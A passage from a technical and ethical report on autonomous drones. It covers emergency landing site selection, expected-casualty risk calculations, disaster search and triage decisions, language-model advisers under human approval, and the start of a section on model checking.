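Glaab and colleagues traced the delay to errors in locating the car. The camera captured the car, but the software sometimes placed it outside the site. When the drone is high up, a small error in its estimated heading or tilt shifts the car's calculated position by several metres.

Movement detection also misses anyone who keeps still, such as a person asleep on the grass. Glaab and colleagues suggest sounding an alarm to make people move, or using an infrared camera to detect body heat. The alarm would not help with someone who is unconscious or can't hear it.

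In the 2019 tests the drone had only one landing site, a circle with a radius of about nine metres, and the car was in it. The software divided the circle into quarters and aimed for the quarter farthest from the car. It made the final choice when the drone was at a height of 20 metres, the lowest point from which the camera could see the whole circle. The software chose correctly in 13 of 19 flights.

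The camera found the car in every flight, and Petty and colleagues again attribute the failures to errors in locating it. For a circle of this size, the error had to be below two or three metres. The worst error at the decision height was about eight metres, and tolerating it would require a site with a radius of around 32 metres. In simulation, with perfect location data, the software had chosen correctly every time.

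For safety, the driver took the car out of the circle once the drone had committed to landing. The tests therefore don't show what would happen if a person walked into the circle during the last 20 metres of the descent. At 1.5 metres per second, the speed used in the 2018 flights, those 20 metres take about 13 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to cross the site.

An abort rule needs to cover those seconds. Above the commit height, the drone can divert to another site if it has enough energy to reach it, and otherwise steer to a clear part of the same site. Below that height, climbing away may use up the last of the battery and cause an uncontrolled fall, so the drone should move sideways and sound its alarm. The rule must also limit how many times the drone can change sites, or a drone above a busy park could fly from one occupied site to the next until it runs out of power.

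### Systems that read the scene

Safe2Ditch works only where somebody has prepared a list of landing sites. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 instead look for a site in the camera image or on a map. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (De la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gives each part of the image a risk score, from 0 for grass to 4 for people and vehicles. The software looks for a low score close to the drone and pauses the descent if its choice becomes unstable.

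The system also keeps the highest danger score it has recorded at each place. A stretch of road therefore stays rated as dangerous after a car has passed, which is sensible because another may follow. However, one false detection can permanently rule out a good site.

They tested the software on a simulated drone that moved over real video of four urban scenes, with 100 trials for each setting. A trial counted as a success if no high-risk object was within half a metre of the landing point, which is very close to a spinning rotor. The software succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, against 45% to 86% for landing points chosen at random. In one scene with moving traffic, it succeeded in 93% of trials, but a hazard was within one metre in 8% of trials and between one and two metres away in another 25%.

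The scoring also depended on image-recognition software, because the footage had no independent record of safe landing areas. If the software missed a person both during the descent and in the reference view from 30 metres, the landing would count as a success. Giving people and vehicles the same score also fits poorly with rules that put people ahead of property, because landing on a pedestrian would score no worse than landing on a parked car.

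Qian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing*, describe NeuroSymLand, a system that keeps the landing rules separate from the camera software. A language model drafts the rules before the flight, and experts review the resulting choices and ask for changes. In flight, the drone applies the finished rules without the language model. NeuroSymLand succeeded in 61 of 72 simulated scenarios, compared with between 37 and 57 for the four other systems tested.

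Because the rules are written out, a reader can check them. One marks a paved area as hazardous if it contains a person, dog, bicycle or car. None of the 13 published rules does the same for people on grass, and under the last rule a site is safe if no hazard applies. By those rules alone, a drone could land on someone sitting on the grass. The 13 are examples from a larger set, which may cover this case. The solvers described in an earlier section can find gaps of this kind.

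NeuroSymLand also changes its priorities with the mission. In a rescue it gives most weight to landing near the person in need, and in an emergency it favours a short manoeuvre. These weights apply only to sites that pass the hazard rules. If every site fails, all score zero, so the design still needs a ranked fallback.

Camera images don't show what a place is used for. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines satellite images with map data, the time of day and local events. A school playground is flat and open, but the software should reject it at 10 a.m. on a weekday and might accept it at midnight.

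Hua and colleagues tested the software on 200 questions, each with four possible sites. It identified both the best and the worst site in 67% to 68% of cases. In 8% to 11% it made a clear mistake, either rejecting the best site or accepting the worst. Without the map data, the success rate fell to between 40% and 44%. They report an error rate of 5% after leaving out 80 difficult cases. But these cases are 40% of the test, and many depended on the time or the context, which the system was supposed to understand.

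The same tests show that a cautious model can miss many suitable sites. At an earlier stage, the team compared how well several models recognised suitable sites. On images of Potsdam, only 3.3% of the sites accepted by the most cautious model were unsuitable, but it found just 50.9% of the suitable ones. The model they chose found 77.2%, but 17% of the sites it accepted were unsuitable. A drone with several minutes of power can use the cautious model, but if a drone has only 30 seconds left, that model may reject the only site within reach.

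Speed is another problem for language models. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used models that read images to choose landing places in a simulated city. From 20 starting points, 75% of the landings were safe and two ended on highways. The models' average reply times ranged from about 4 to 26 seconds, and the city test used the slowest model. The system consults the model at least twice, to choose a site and then to confirm it, which could take 52 of the 60 seconds in the battery example. Newer models may be faster, but a model in the cloud would still be useless if the drone lost its connection.

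*Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) describes software that chose open grassy medians in 94% of frames from real drone video and ruled out a road once it detected a vehicle there. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026), a simulated drone kept farther from people and vehicles, but its route grew by 26%, from 54.5 to 68.7 metres, and a drone with a failing battery might not be able to fly the extra distance.

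All of these newer tests used images, recorded video or simulation. They are evidence that software can recognise many suitable places, but not that a damaged drone would reach them.

### The ground-risk formula

The systems above score sites in units that have no meaning outside the software. Expected casualties, the average number of people an action would kill or seriously injure, are easier to check and compare. For one possible point of impact, the formula is

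*E* = *P* × *D* × *A* × *K*

*P* is the probability that the drone comes down there, *D* the number of people per square metre, *A* the area the drone strikes, and *K* the probability that a person it strikes is killed or seriously injured.

*P* depends on the fault and the distance. Ancel, Young and colleagues estimate it in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* from the wind and the condition of the motors, battery and autopilot. They call a loss of control "improbable" if its probability is below 0.01, "remote" up to 0.1, "probable" up to 0.5 and "frequent" above that. Separate software predicts where the drone would hit the ground.

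*D* varies by place and hour. Young and colleagues used a population map divided into 10-metre squares, with a new estimate for each hour. One person in a square means 0.01 people per square metre, or 10,000 per square kilometre. Ancel and colleagues added data from mobile phone masts and from the badge readers at NASA's own site, though most neighbourhoods would not have badge readers.

*A* is larger than the drone because any part of the aircraft can hit any part of a person. For example, a drone 0.7 metres wide that falls vertically will hit a standing person 0.6 metres wide if their centres are within 0.65 metres of each other, which gives an area of about 1.3 square metres. If the drone comes in at 20 degrees to the ground and the person is 1.8 metres tall, it can hit them anywhere along the last five metres of its path, and the area grows to about 8 square metres.

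*K* depends on the drone's weight, speed and construction, and on which part of the body it hits. The 2.5-kilogram drone in the 2018 Safe2Ditch tests had about 3 joules of kinetic energy at its normal descent speed and 125 joules at cruising speed. A slow landing should therefore be much less dangerous than a crash, although the rotors can still cut. The manufacturer should measure *K* in impact tests on the particular model.

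The formula has to include the journey as well as the site. If *r* is the probability of reaching a site, the total is

*E* = *r* × *D*_site × *A* × *K* + (1 − *r*) × *D*_route × *A* × *K*

Young and colleagues' software does this in more detail by simulating a failure every ten metres along the route. Each onboard assessment takes about 50 milliseconds with a simple model of the drone's fall and 500 to 700 milliseconds with a more realistic one, which is still fast enough for most forced landings.

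### The car park and the field

In this illustrative example, the drone can try for the car park or the empty field from the battery example. If it fails on the way to either, it falls on housing. *A* is 8 square metres and *K* is 0.3 throughout. The car park has 0.0002 people per square metre, the housing 0.002 and the field none.

For the car park, the expected casualties are

0.98 × 0.0002 × 8 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.002 × 8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00057

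For the field, they are

0.80 × 0 × 8 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.002 × 8 × 0.3 = 0.00096

A rule that always prefers an empty site would choose the field, even though that option carries about 70% more risk. Ethan's ranking in the low-fuel scenario has the same weakness because its labels don't include the chance of failing to reach the site.

The answer changes when the probability of reaching the field exceeds 0.882. In the battery example, moving the field five seconds closer raises that probability to about 0.89, which is just enough. An error of a few seconds in the estimated flying time can therefore change the answer.

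*A* and *K* appear in every term, so if they are the same everywhere, they cancel out of the comparison. The choice then depends on the chance of reaching each site and the ratio between the population densities. An operator who is unsure whether *K* is 0.1 or 0.5 can still tell which site is safer, although the total risk would be uncertain by a factor of five.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time. Its figures are also illustrative.

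| Change | Car park | Field | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00057 | 0.00096 | Car park |
| Chance of reaching the field rises to 0.90 | 0.00057 | 0.00048 | Field |
| Camera that detects 90% of people sees nobody in the car park | 0.00014 | 0.00096 | Car park |
| Roofs protect three-quarters of the people in the housing | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | Field |
| Parachute cuts *K* to 0.05 after a failure on the way | 0.00049 | 0.00016 | Field |
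| Night, with fewer people in the car park and outside the houses | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | Almost equal |

A camera image that shows no people in the car park reduces the estimated risk there but does not eliminate it. In the third row, the software cuts the expected number of people in the car park to a tenth of the original figure because the camera misses one person in ten. Taking another image helps only if it could reveal someone the first one missed, and a person under a tree may be hidden in every frame.

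A missed person can also make the field the wrong choice. If the drone has a 0.90 chance of reaching the field, one undetected walker in its 2.5 hectares makes the two sites equal. The drone should treat "nobody detected" as a low density of people, based on camera tests, and never as zero.

Shelter has a large effect because most people in a residential area are indoors much of the time. NASA's severity model includes the chance that a drone will penetrate a roof. In this example, the field becomes the safer site once roofs protect about 46% of the residents. Ignoring roofs to avoid understating the risk is reasonable when deciding whether to allow a flight, but here it overstates the risk of failure over the housing and sends the drone to the car park even when the field is safer.

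A parachute reduces the speed of impact but gives the wind more time to move the drone. At a descent rate of 5 metres per second, a fall from 60 metres takes 12 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres per second would carry the drone 96 metres. The software therefore has to take into account the population density downwind. It also needs the minimum height at which the parachute can be released and still open fully, because a parachute released too late may not slow the drone.

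The night-time row uses assumed densities of 0.00002 people per square metre in the car park and 0.0001 outside the houses. Both risks are much lower than by day, but an ordinary camera is less likely to spot the few people who are outside. If a late event has filled the car park, a population map based on a typical night will be wrong. A thermal camera helps on a cool night, but it helps less over tarmac that is still warm from the sun.

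Average values should not hide a serious risk in one place. In the table that Ancel and colleagues used to decide whether a drone should land, the lowest severity band covers any casualty probability up to 0.25. A drone with a 40% chance of losing control, and a 20% chance of hurting somebody if it did, would continue its flight despite an 8% overall chance of losing control and hurting somebody. These settings were for research flights at NASA's site, and the bands would need to be far narrower over a city. Regulators' risk classes, which a later section covers, start from the same factors.

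### Who should bear the risk

The strongest argument for minimising expected casualties is that it counts everybody equally. The drone needs no information about who anyone is, and over many emergencies the rule injures the fewest people. A rule that injured more people would also be hard to justify to the additional people hurt.

But the total does not show how the risk is divided among people. Suppose, in line with the densities in the example, that the car park covers 5,000 square metres and has one person in it, while the housing covers 100,000 square metres and has 200 residents. If the drone heads for the car park, the person there has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of death or serious injury. If it heads for the field, each resident has about a 1 in 208,000 chance. Heading for the field creates a higher total risk, but heading for the car park places nearly all the risk on one person.

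A limit on individual risk would prevent this. If nobody may face more than a 1 in 10,000 risk in one landing, the drone has to try for the field. The argument for a limit is that each person has a claim not to be put in serious danger for the benefit of others, however many. The argument against it is that it would injure more people on average, and that splitting a risk among 200 residents does not make it disappear. Like any absolute prohibition, a limit can also rule out every site.

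Limits on individual risk may be more useful when applied over a year than in a single emergency. If a delivery company uses one allotment as its emergency site for every route, the same few gardeners bear the risk each time. A single drone can't detect this pattern in flight, but the operator can count the expected landings before approval and add other sites.

Some people would give children extra weight because they have more of their lives ahead of them, and because a small child may not understand an alarm or get out of the way. If a child is more likely to die from the same impact, the formula should already reflect that through a higher *K*, which doesn't imply that the child's life is worth more. Any weight beyond that is a moral choice, and many people would object to software ranking strangers by age.

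It would also be easy to apply badly. Suppose half the people in the car park are children and each child counts as three adults. The car park's weighted risk rises to 0.00104, above the field's 0.00096, so the field becomes the better choice. But if a quarter of the people in the housing are also children, the risks become 0.00108 for the car park and 0.00144 for the field, and the car park is better again. A drone whose camera recognises children on a playground but not in the gardens along the route would therefore compare the sites wrongly.

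The case for giving bystanders extra weight rests on consent. The operator's staff chose to work near drones, and a customer waiting for a parcel gets some benefit from the flight, while a passer-by may get none. This supports landing in the operator's own yard when the risks are similar. The case for the yard is much weaker when many staff are there or when they have no real choice about being there. The distinction between customers and bystanders is also hard to apply, because a camera can't reliably tell a customer from a neighbour.

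For most civil drones, it is probably best to count everybody equally in flight and handle special protection during planning. The operator can exclude school grounds as landing sites during school hours, avoid using the same site repeatedly and set a regulator-approved limit on the risk to any one person. These measures protect children and bystanders without requiring the drone to identify them from the air.

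### When a manned aircraft is in the way

The route to a landing site may cross the path of a helicopter. Destroying the drone would avoid a collision, and a machine is worth less than a person, but the drone could fall on people below. The decision therefore has to compare the risk to them with the risk to the people in the helicopter.

Suppose the helicopter has four people aboard and the drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it if it flies on. If half of such collisions would kill or seriously injure everyone aboard, the expected casualties from flying on are 0.001 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.002, leaving out the small risk at the landing site. Shutting down the motors would give expected casualties of 0.00048 over the car park and 0.0048 over the housing. On these illustrative figures, the drone should shut down its motors over the car park but fly on over the housing, unless the chance of collision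 exceeds about 1 in 400.

Ancel and colleagues cite an earlier design that makes a similar trade-off, choosing a landing strategy by combining the population below, the density of air traffic and the distance to the site. NASA's Moral Compass and Ethan rely more on a fixed order of priority, in which avoiding the manned aircraft normally comes first.

There are good arguments for the fixed order. A damaged drone's estimate of the collision risk may be wrong by a factor of ten, and the helicopter's crew may not see the drone. The calculation above also leaves out the people a falling helicopter could hit. Including them would strengthen the case for sacrificing the drone, especially over housing.

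Even so, the drone should shut down its motors only as a last resort. It can first turn, descend or hover, if able, and delay landing until the helicopter has passed. If the drone must be sacrificed and has a few seconds left, it should use them to move away from the helicopter and towards emptier ground. The software can update the location of the nearest such ground throughout the flight, just as it stores a failsafe in case the rule layer crashes.

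## Decisions in disaster response: whom to search for, whom to help and when to ask a person

A drone that is working properly can still face ethical decisions when the people below it are in danger. In a flood, fire or earthquake, the software or its operator has to choose where to search first, whether to stay with a person the drone has found, where to drop a small amount of aid, whether to film people in distress and whether to enter closed airspace. The ranked policies described earlier give little help with these choices because they compare harms the drone might cause. Most of the harm in a disaster comes from the disaster itself, and the drone's choices affect who gets help in time.

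### Five decisions and who should make them

The times in this table are rough estimates and would vary with the disaster.

| Decision | Time available | Information needed | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which area to search first | 10 minutes or more before take-off, 1 to 5 minutes after a new clue | Last known positions, likely survivors in each area, spread of the hazard | Software proposes, a person approves | Continue the approved search |
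| Stay with a victim or search on | 1 to 2 minutes | Victim's condition, rescuers' arrival time, what the drone can do for the victim | Software proposes, a person approves | Follow a fixed rule |
| Where to drop limited aid | 2 to 10 minutes | Who needs what, and whether they can reach it safely | A person | Keep the aid and report the need |
| Whether to film people in distress | Almost none in flight | Purpose of the footage, who may see it, when to delete it | A fixed rule | Follow the same rule |
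| Whether to enter closed airspace | A few minutes | Reason for the closure, aircraft inside | The authority that closed it | Stay out |

A person is better placed than the drone to decide who gets aid, because the drone can sense little of what matters to that choice. Suppose it carries one packet of life jackets, and its camera shows six people on a roof and one in a tree. A rule based on headcount would send the packet to the roof, but the roof may stay dry for hours while the person in the tree is losing their grip. A dispatcher who has spoken to callers may also know that someone on the roof needs insulin. A fixed rule can still govern the drop itself, for example by forbidding drops that would make people enter the water to reach the packet.

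Filming, by contrast, needs rules written in advance, because the drone cannot search with its camera off and no operator has time to consider privacy for each casualty. The team can write separate rules for viewing, storing and sharing the images. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rescue exercise in Virginia in which a medic cut the clothes off a manikin to treat it. At a real accident, a drone recording overhead would have filmed an undressed patient. One suitable rule would be to stop storing close-up video once a medic reaches the casualty, unless the medic asks for it.

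The rules should also limit later uses of the data and software. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of human-swarm teams for a Dutch research project, Longo (2026) warns that disaster-mapping data may become useful for national security, and that software for finding vulnerable people may later be used to pick out "suspicious" behaviour. A deletion date and a list of permitted uses are easier to agree on before a flood than after it, when the footage exists and other agencies want it.

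### Staying with one victim or searching for more

Suppose a drone finds a woman holding on to a tree in a flood at night. A rescue boat is 20 minutes away, and the drone has 20 minutes of useful flight left. The software estimates that a search of a nearby sector of flooded houses would find four survivors. These numbers are illustrative.

If the drone leaves, the woman has a 70% chance of surviving. If it stays and guides the boat to her with its light, her chance rises to 85%, so staying saves 0.15 lives on average. If it searches the houses, it has a 50% chance of finding each survivor, and early discovery raises that person's chance of survival from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is

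4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 lives

A "most lives" rule therefore sends the drone to the houses. The calculation compares how many lives the drone can be expected to save in each place, rather than how many people are in danger there. The two options are equal if the sector holds 1.5 survivors, which is a narrow margin for an estimate that may come from a population map. If there is a 70% chance that everyone left before the flood, the expected number of survivors falls to 1.2, the gain from searching falls to 0.12 lives, and the drone should stay.

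A "do not abandon" rule applies regardless of this arithmetic. Written like the earlier firefighting rules, it might read: "when the drone finds a living victim, then stay, unless a rescuer or another drone takes over or the battery reaches its reserve." One reason for the rule is that the woman may stop calling to passing boats because she thinks help has arrived, so leaving her could make her worse off than if the drone had never come. Another is that survivors who have seen drones fly away may not trust the next one.

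But the rule can also stop a search. If seven drones each find somebody in the first street, all seven stay there and none searches the second. The "most lives" rule may instead make a drone leave every person it finds while a large area remains unsearched, including those it could help most by staying a few minutes longer.

A better option may be missing from the list. The drone could spend two minutes dropping a flashing light and telling the woman that a boat is coming. This might keep two-thirds of the benefit of staying (0.10 lives) and take a tenth of the search time.

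| Option | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Stay for 20 minutes | 0.15 |
| Search for 20 minutes | 0.40 |
| Drop a light, then search for 18 minutes | 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46 |

While the link works, the software should propose this option and let a person approve it, because the person may know of a closer boat. If the link is lost, nobody can receive the woman's position, and finding four more people gains nothing until the drone reports them. The fixed rule for a lost link should therefore be to mark the place, speak to the victim, fly to where the link returns, report, and then come back if the battery allows.

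### Acting on an uncertain clue

Search drones rarely find evidence as clear as a woman in a tree. They more often find a hat, a footprint or something red in a bush, and must decide whether to change the search because of it. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a planning system that limits when a drone may act on such clues without asking a person.

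CAIRN assigns a probability to each of five search strategies, which cover trails, shelters, waterways, contour lines and the region around the last known position. The starting probabilities depend on the terrain, the weather and the missing person. For example, a young child usually stays near the last known position, while a healthy adult travels farther and often follows trails.

When a camera detects a possible clue, a language model assesses its relevance and proposes a plan. The software combines the relevance score with two confidence scores to get a strength, γ. If the clue supports strategy *s*, which has probability *P*, the new probability is

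*P*_new = (1 + γ) × *P* / (1 + γ × *P*)

In one published example, the region search has a probability of 0.65 and the waterways search 0.12. A red hat found in a lake matches the missing girl's clothing and counts as a clue of strength 0.8, which raises the probability of the waterways search to about 0.20 and lowers that of the region search to 0.59. On these figures, the waterways search would need three such clues to overtake the region search, so a single find can't redirect the swarm, however confident the language model is.

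The first guardrail depends on how evenly the probability is spread across the strategies. If one strategy is much more probable than the others, a drone may act within it or switch to it, but needs a person's permission for any other switch. If several are almost equally probable, the drone may switch among them and only has to notify the operator. In a second example, four strategies have probabilities between 0.21 and 0.23, and the drone needs permission only to switch to the fifth, at 0.12.

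This gives the drone the most freedom when the model is least certain. That is defensible because switching between nearly equal strategies risks little and constant questions would slow the search. But the probabilities may be nearly equal because the model lacks a fact that a person has, such as the girl's favourite fishing spot, which her father mentioned in a phone call. Notifying a person helps only if they read the message and have time to respond.

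The second guardrail weighs the resources an action uses against its expected value. If the detour is short, a drone may inspect a red object in a tree without asking a person. Otherwise, it stores the image and location for later. Cleland-Huang and colleagues use a detour of about two minutes to explain the rule and one of ten minutes in their simulated mission. Both counted as short enough, although ten minutes is a quarter of the flying time of one aircraft they plan to use. The threshold therefore needs as much scrutiny as any other rule.

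Every plan must stay within a safety envelope that is separate from all this reasoning. The envelope includes a minimum height, a maximum range, closed areas and a battery reserve, much like the limits that run-time assurance enforces.

The tests took place in a simulator and used seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. In the mission described in detail, seven drones searched for a girl near a lake in the Rocky Mountains. The software rejected a pair of spectacles and accepted a doll. After a drone found a red hat, an operator confirmed the change to a water search, and a drone found the girl on the shore.

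Cleland-Huang and colleagues report that the system behaved as expected but give no success rate or comparison with an ordinary grid search. They set many of the probabilities by their own judgement and placed the relevant clues along routes the person might reasonably have taken, so a real child who behaved unusually would be a harder test. Rescue experts had not yet validated the decisions, and the team had not yet tested the system in real flights.

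Speed is also a problem. In the published results, each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five stages from judging relevance to deciding whether to involve a person would take about two and a half to four minutes. A newer model may be faster. Another problem is that the formula for γ weights relevance and confidence equally, so a clear view of the wrong hat can count as evidence when it should not. If both confidence scores are high, an object of low relevance still gets a strength of 0.45, more than half that of the red hat, unless an earlier stage discards it.

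### Software advisers and closed airspace

CAIRN's third guardrail consults software advisers on safety, ethics and regulation. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) describes an earlier version, RAVEN, in which the advisers comment on events for a human operator but do not control the drone. Each adviser is a language model with its own instructions and standards. The safety adviser uses a US military standard for hazards, the ethics adviser uses European data-protection law and Red Cross codes, and the regulation adviser uses American rules for small drones.

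When RAVEN detects a significant change in the mission, it uses the language model to select the relevant advisers. For example, if the wind rises to 22 miles per hour and the forecast is worsening, only the safety adviser responds, and it advises flying lower and slower and being ready to abort. The model then shortens the advice to two sentences for the operator. A summary that short could omit a disagreement between advisers, which is often what the operator most needs to see.

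The team wrote 15 scenarios for emergency-response swarms, including high wind, low batteries, expiring flight permissions, privacy in crowded areas and work near restricted airspace. Five scenarios combined all three kinds of problem, and one was a normal flight in which the advisers correctly gave no advice. The team used these scenarios to find faults and rewrite the instructions, so good results on them would prove little. For the evaluation, the team stopped changing the system and used three new scenarios from two researchers with drone expertise. No operators took part.

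The new scenarios were a forced landing on a neighbour's lawn with 15% battery, a search for a missing person 80 metres from a prison, and an inspection beside a tall building in gusty wind. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang conclude that the advice suited each situation and that each adviser kept to its own subject.

The published responses to the lawn scenario are less reassuring because the advice conflicts. The safety adviser told the operator to speed up the delivery or land safely, and to find a valid landing zone quickly. The regulation adviser said to keep strictly away from the private property during the final approach, although the scenario had the drone landing there. An operator with five minutes of battery left would have to decide which instruction took priority. The ranked rules from earlier sections would have set that priority before the flight.

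In another conflict, the ethics adviser recommended turning off the cameras to protect privacy, while the regulation adviser recommended that they keep recording to document the flight. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang think this usefully shows competing concerns. A rule writer can mostly remove the conflict by having the drone log its position, commands and sensor status without storing pictures of faces. Where images are necessary, the drone can encrypt them and restrict who may open them.

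It is harder to decide in advance whether a drone may enter closed airspace. In an example from the CAIRN work, a drone would have to cross protected airspace to investigate signs of a capsized boat. The regulation adviser might object, the ethics adviser might judge the violation justified because lives are at stake, and the safety adviser might assess the hazards on the route. If they disagree, the operator decides.

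Authorities often close airspace over a disaster because rescue helicopters are flying low inside it, and the drone's operator may not know where they are. A request to enter should therefore go to whoever controls the airspace rather than to the operator. It should include the drone's route, height and expected time inside, and its evidence that a boat is there. If no answer comes, the drone should stay outside and send its best image of the scene so that a helicopter crew can look for the boat. An adviser that argues for entry because somebody might be drowning should also consider the risk to the people in the helicopter.

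### Machine assessment of casualties

Once the drones have found people, somebody has to decide whom to treat first, a process called triage. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a three-year contest, the Triage Challenge, for machines that find casualties and assess them from a distance. In the 2025 round, medics and the contest teams worked together for the first time (DARPA, 2025).

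The final ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at a training site in Texas. RoboScout, a team led by the University of Maryland, won $1.5 million with drones and three robot dogs. The drones searched open ground while the dogs went into buildings and looked under vehicles. According to *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026), medics saw each casualty as a pin on a tablet, coloured to show who most needed care.

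Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) describes one scenario, a tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties in buildings, cellars and cars. Volunteers played the injured, and the organisers warmed the fake blood so that it would cool on the ground like real blood. RoboScout and its medics found everyone the organisers had placed, while medics working without machines found about half. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* adds that two medics worked with the robots in 25-minute runs, and the team identified three casualties who seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding.

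Both outlets rely on the same Ars Technica report, so they do not independently confirm the result. The result is still impressive, because a casualty whom nobody finds gets no treatment. It gives less support to letting drones decide alone, because the team controlled its machines by hand for almost 40% of each run and the dogs covered the places a drone cannot see. DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, also said that the models still needed checking against data from real trauma patients, because they had been trained mainly on simulated conditions.

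The contest had known correct answers because the organisers knew where each casualty was and what injuries they were simulating. A real triage decision may have no agreed answer. For example, one experienced medic might give the last unit of blood to the sickest patient, while another might give it to the patient most likely to survive with it.

DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, studies decisions of this kind. Its researchers try to measure the traits on which expert decision-makers differ and build software whose choices match those of a chosen expert. Under the original plan, triage professionals would compare decisions without knowing which came from software, then say which decision-maker they would trust with the job. Such a test can show that medics would accept the software, but a hospital or rescue service still has to choose whose priorities to copy, because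 software that matches one medic won't match another who has different priorities.

High accuracy scores can hide this problem. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) built software that makes five decisions in order. It decides whether a message about a disaster is informative, what kind of aid the message concerns, and how severe the damage looks in images from people on the ground, from satellites and from drones. They report 38.93% higher accuracy than human operators, who were disaster victims, volunteers and other stakeholders.

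Accuracy here means agreement with labels that other people had assigned to tweets and images from past disasters. None of the five decisions involves choosing which of two people to help. For the decision about aid, Dcruz and colleagues merged "injured or dead people" and "missing or found people" into one category, "affected individuals". Software trained on that category cannot distinguish between people who need to be searched for, people who need medical care and people who are already safe.

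### People whom the sensors miss

The people a drone detects poorly may be the last to get help. Joshua Gaus, the lead drone engineer on the RoboScout team, explains in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that casualties may be half-buried, hidden by foliage or missing a limb. Human searchers recognise such cases well, but software will miss them if its training data contained nothing similar.

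Even after detecting a casualty, a drone may misjudge their condition. Longo cites a 2023 test by Mösch and colleagues in which a drone's estimates of heart rate had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed completely in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results, and injured people are more likely than healthy test subjects to be dirty, bloody and partly covered. If a rescue service gave priority to anyone above 120 beats per minute, an error of 14.3 beats could wrongly prioritise a casualty whose true rate was 110.

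Longo's larger concern is that "visible to the system" gradually comes to mean "eligible for rescue". If the map becomes the official picture of the disaster, people under rubble or indoors are left out of the plan and later out of the public account.

Rescue without drones also misses people. In Texas, medics on their own found only about half the casualties, so rejecting drones would not have been fairer to the other half. This is a good argument for using drones, but it doesn't show that the remaining failures are spread fairly, because a system can find more people overall and still delay help to the same kinds of people every time.

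Software can partly correct for this by dividing the number of people it detects in an area by its detection rate there. Suppose it finds eight people in a park, where it detects 80% of those present, and two in a collapsed street, where it detects 20%. The raw count is four times higher in the park, but the corrected estimate is ten people in each place. If the software detects nobody, the formula gives zero whatever the detection rate, so it should instead use an estimate of how many people were there before the disaster. The map should also mark areas that the drones have searched badly, so that a commander can send dogs or people there.

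The same principle applies to medical readings. If the software cannot read a casualty's pulse, it should show "unknown" and send someone to check, and never treat the missing reading as a sign that the casualty can wait. The Aerial Remote Triage System, which Longo also describes, has a separate violet category for people who appear dead, because its designers believed that nobody could ethically declare a death from the air.

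All these corrections depend on knowing how often the sensors fail and for whom. Longo recommends measuring missed detections, unusable readings and cases placed in the wrong priority category, as well as average accuracy. Most existing studies used healthy volunteers, simulated injuries or small samples. Teams have good reason to send help where a drone detects casualties, but until they have measured failure rates on real casualties, a lack of detections is a poor reason to withhold help.

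### Approval without judgement

Asking a person to approve the software's suggestion is a safeguard only if that person can judge whether the suggestion is sound. Longo cites research by Green, who warned in 2022 that requiring human approval can encourage "rubber-stamping", in which operators accept whatever the software suggests. The requirement can then make the system look safer than it is and leave the operator to take the blame for the software's errors (discussed in a later section).

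The workload alone can soon lead even a conscientious operator to approve suggestions by default. If seven drones each send one question every four minutes, the operator gets 105 questions an hour, or one every 34 seconds. For each, the operator has to study an image, a proposed plan and perhaps comments from three advisers.

Designers can reduce the number of questions drones ask, as in CAIRN, where drones can make short detours on their own. Longo suggests leaving search, mapping and hazard detection to the swarm, while people keep authority over rescue priorities, the risks that responders take, privacy-sensitive uses and exceptional cases. If only one question in ten concerned the decisions left to people, the operator in the example would have almost six minutes for each.

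How a question is presented can also affect the operator's answer. A screen that shows "priority 2, 85% confidence" and an approve button encourages the operator to agree. For the most serious decisions, the operator could look at the image and the raw readings and choose a category before seeing the software's suggestion. This takes longer, but the operator would know to look again if the two answers differed. The screen should also show when sensors conflict and when the software has inferred a missing value, because a single confidence score hides both.

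Training exercises can measure how well operators catch wrong suggestions before approving them. If an instructor inserts 20 wrong suggestions into an exercise and the operators approve 18, they have caught only 10%. The rescue service should then redesign the approval task instead of counting it as a safeguard.

Longo cites experiments by Van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) in which advice from software and the delegation of particular tasks preserved people's engagement and ethical compliance better than autonomous triage did. Some designers would have the swarm take over tasks whenever sensors on the operator's body indicate overload. This could help with battery management and route planning, but if the swarm took over rescue priorities, the operator would lose authority in the hardest cases and, over time, the practice needed to handle them.

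None of these remedies helps with a decision that must be made in seconds, such as whether to pull away from a falling wall, so the people with authority still have to agree on a rule for it before the flight.

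## Proving that the software follows its rules

Once people have agreed on a rule for decisions that leave no time to consult them, someone has to check that the software applies it. Model checking can cover far more situations than test flights. A computer lists every state, or combination of stored values, that a decision program can reach, and tests whether a stated property holds in each one.

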